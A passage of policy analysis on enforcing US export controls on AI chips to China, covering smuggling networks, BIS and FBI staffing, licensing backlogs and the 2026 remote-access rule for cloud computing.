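Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, likened using the Entity List to a game of whack-a-mole, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload*. The comparison is fair, since Hao Global resumed work soon after the Atlanta stop, and a network that can no longer use Malaysia can try Thailand. Estevez preferred a technical cut-off above which no chip may go to China, because officials then don't have to guess who will use a chip and for what, though they would still have to enforce the cut-off.

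Moving takes time, though. If a network needs six weeks to find a new supplier, and agents cut off its supplier twice a year, it is out of action for 12 weeks a year. It will lose almost a quarter of its sales unless it can make up for lost time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion costs them more. Little evidence exists so far on how long networks need to recover, which is a good reason for the six-month checks.

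The effect on the FBI's other work depends on which agents it assigns. A chip team with 50 FBI agents would be only about 6 percent the size of the bureau's immigration staffing in September 2025, even by the lowest estimate of that staffing. But the agents most useful for chip cases speak Mandarin or know Chinese intelligence, and other counterintelligence squads need them too. The fairest solution would be to hire for the chip team and let the FBI borrow its agents for a fixed period in a real emergency.

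Honest exporters have the best-supported complaint. BIS became slower at processing licences in 2025 and engaged less with the public, according to Miller & Chevalier. In its 2027 budget case, BIS asks for 1,077 positions but does not mention the licence backlog, according to Sheppard Mullin. The firm also cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that emphasising enforcement while talking less to industry makes it harder for companies to comply.

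This is a reason to hire licensing officers along with the agents, not to let smugglers go. If each cost as much as a new enforcement hire, a tenth of the increase BIS wants for 2027 would pay for about 44 people to process licences and answer questions. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that licensed sales also create work, because someone has to monitor whether buyers keep to the conditions. Companies that can't get an answer may also stop asking, and BIS would then lose a source of tips.

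### When the chips stay where they are

A Chinese company that rents chips in Jakarta is not smuggling them, and until November 2026 it generally broke no American rule. In January 2009, BIS published an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It took the same position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

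Even a well-funded team would be limited in what it could do about past conduct. The November rule includes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals. Prosecutors could try to build a case on those assertions, but they would have to prove that a defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, and his lawyers could show the jury an official opinion that it was lawful.

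The law is clearer for new deals but leaves some room for evasion. The remote-access limit, equal to about 758 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s from each of ten separate data centres, or 7,500 in total. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run finished models for its customers. If the company connected the sites itself, BIS could argue that they had become linked.

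The rule also applies if a data centre goes over the limit after the chips arrive, for example by taking on more Chinese customers, even if its owner had no part in the original export. To detect this, investigators would need contracts, payment records and usage logs, most of which are in other countries. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is strong against companies that want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker against those that already have enough.
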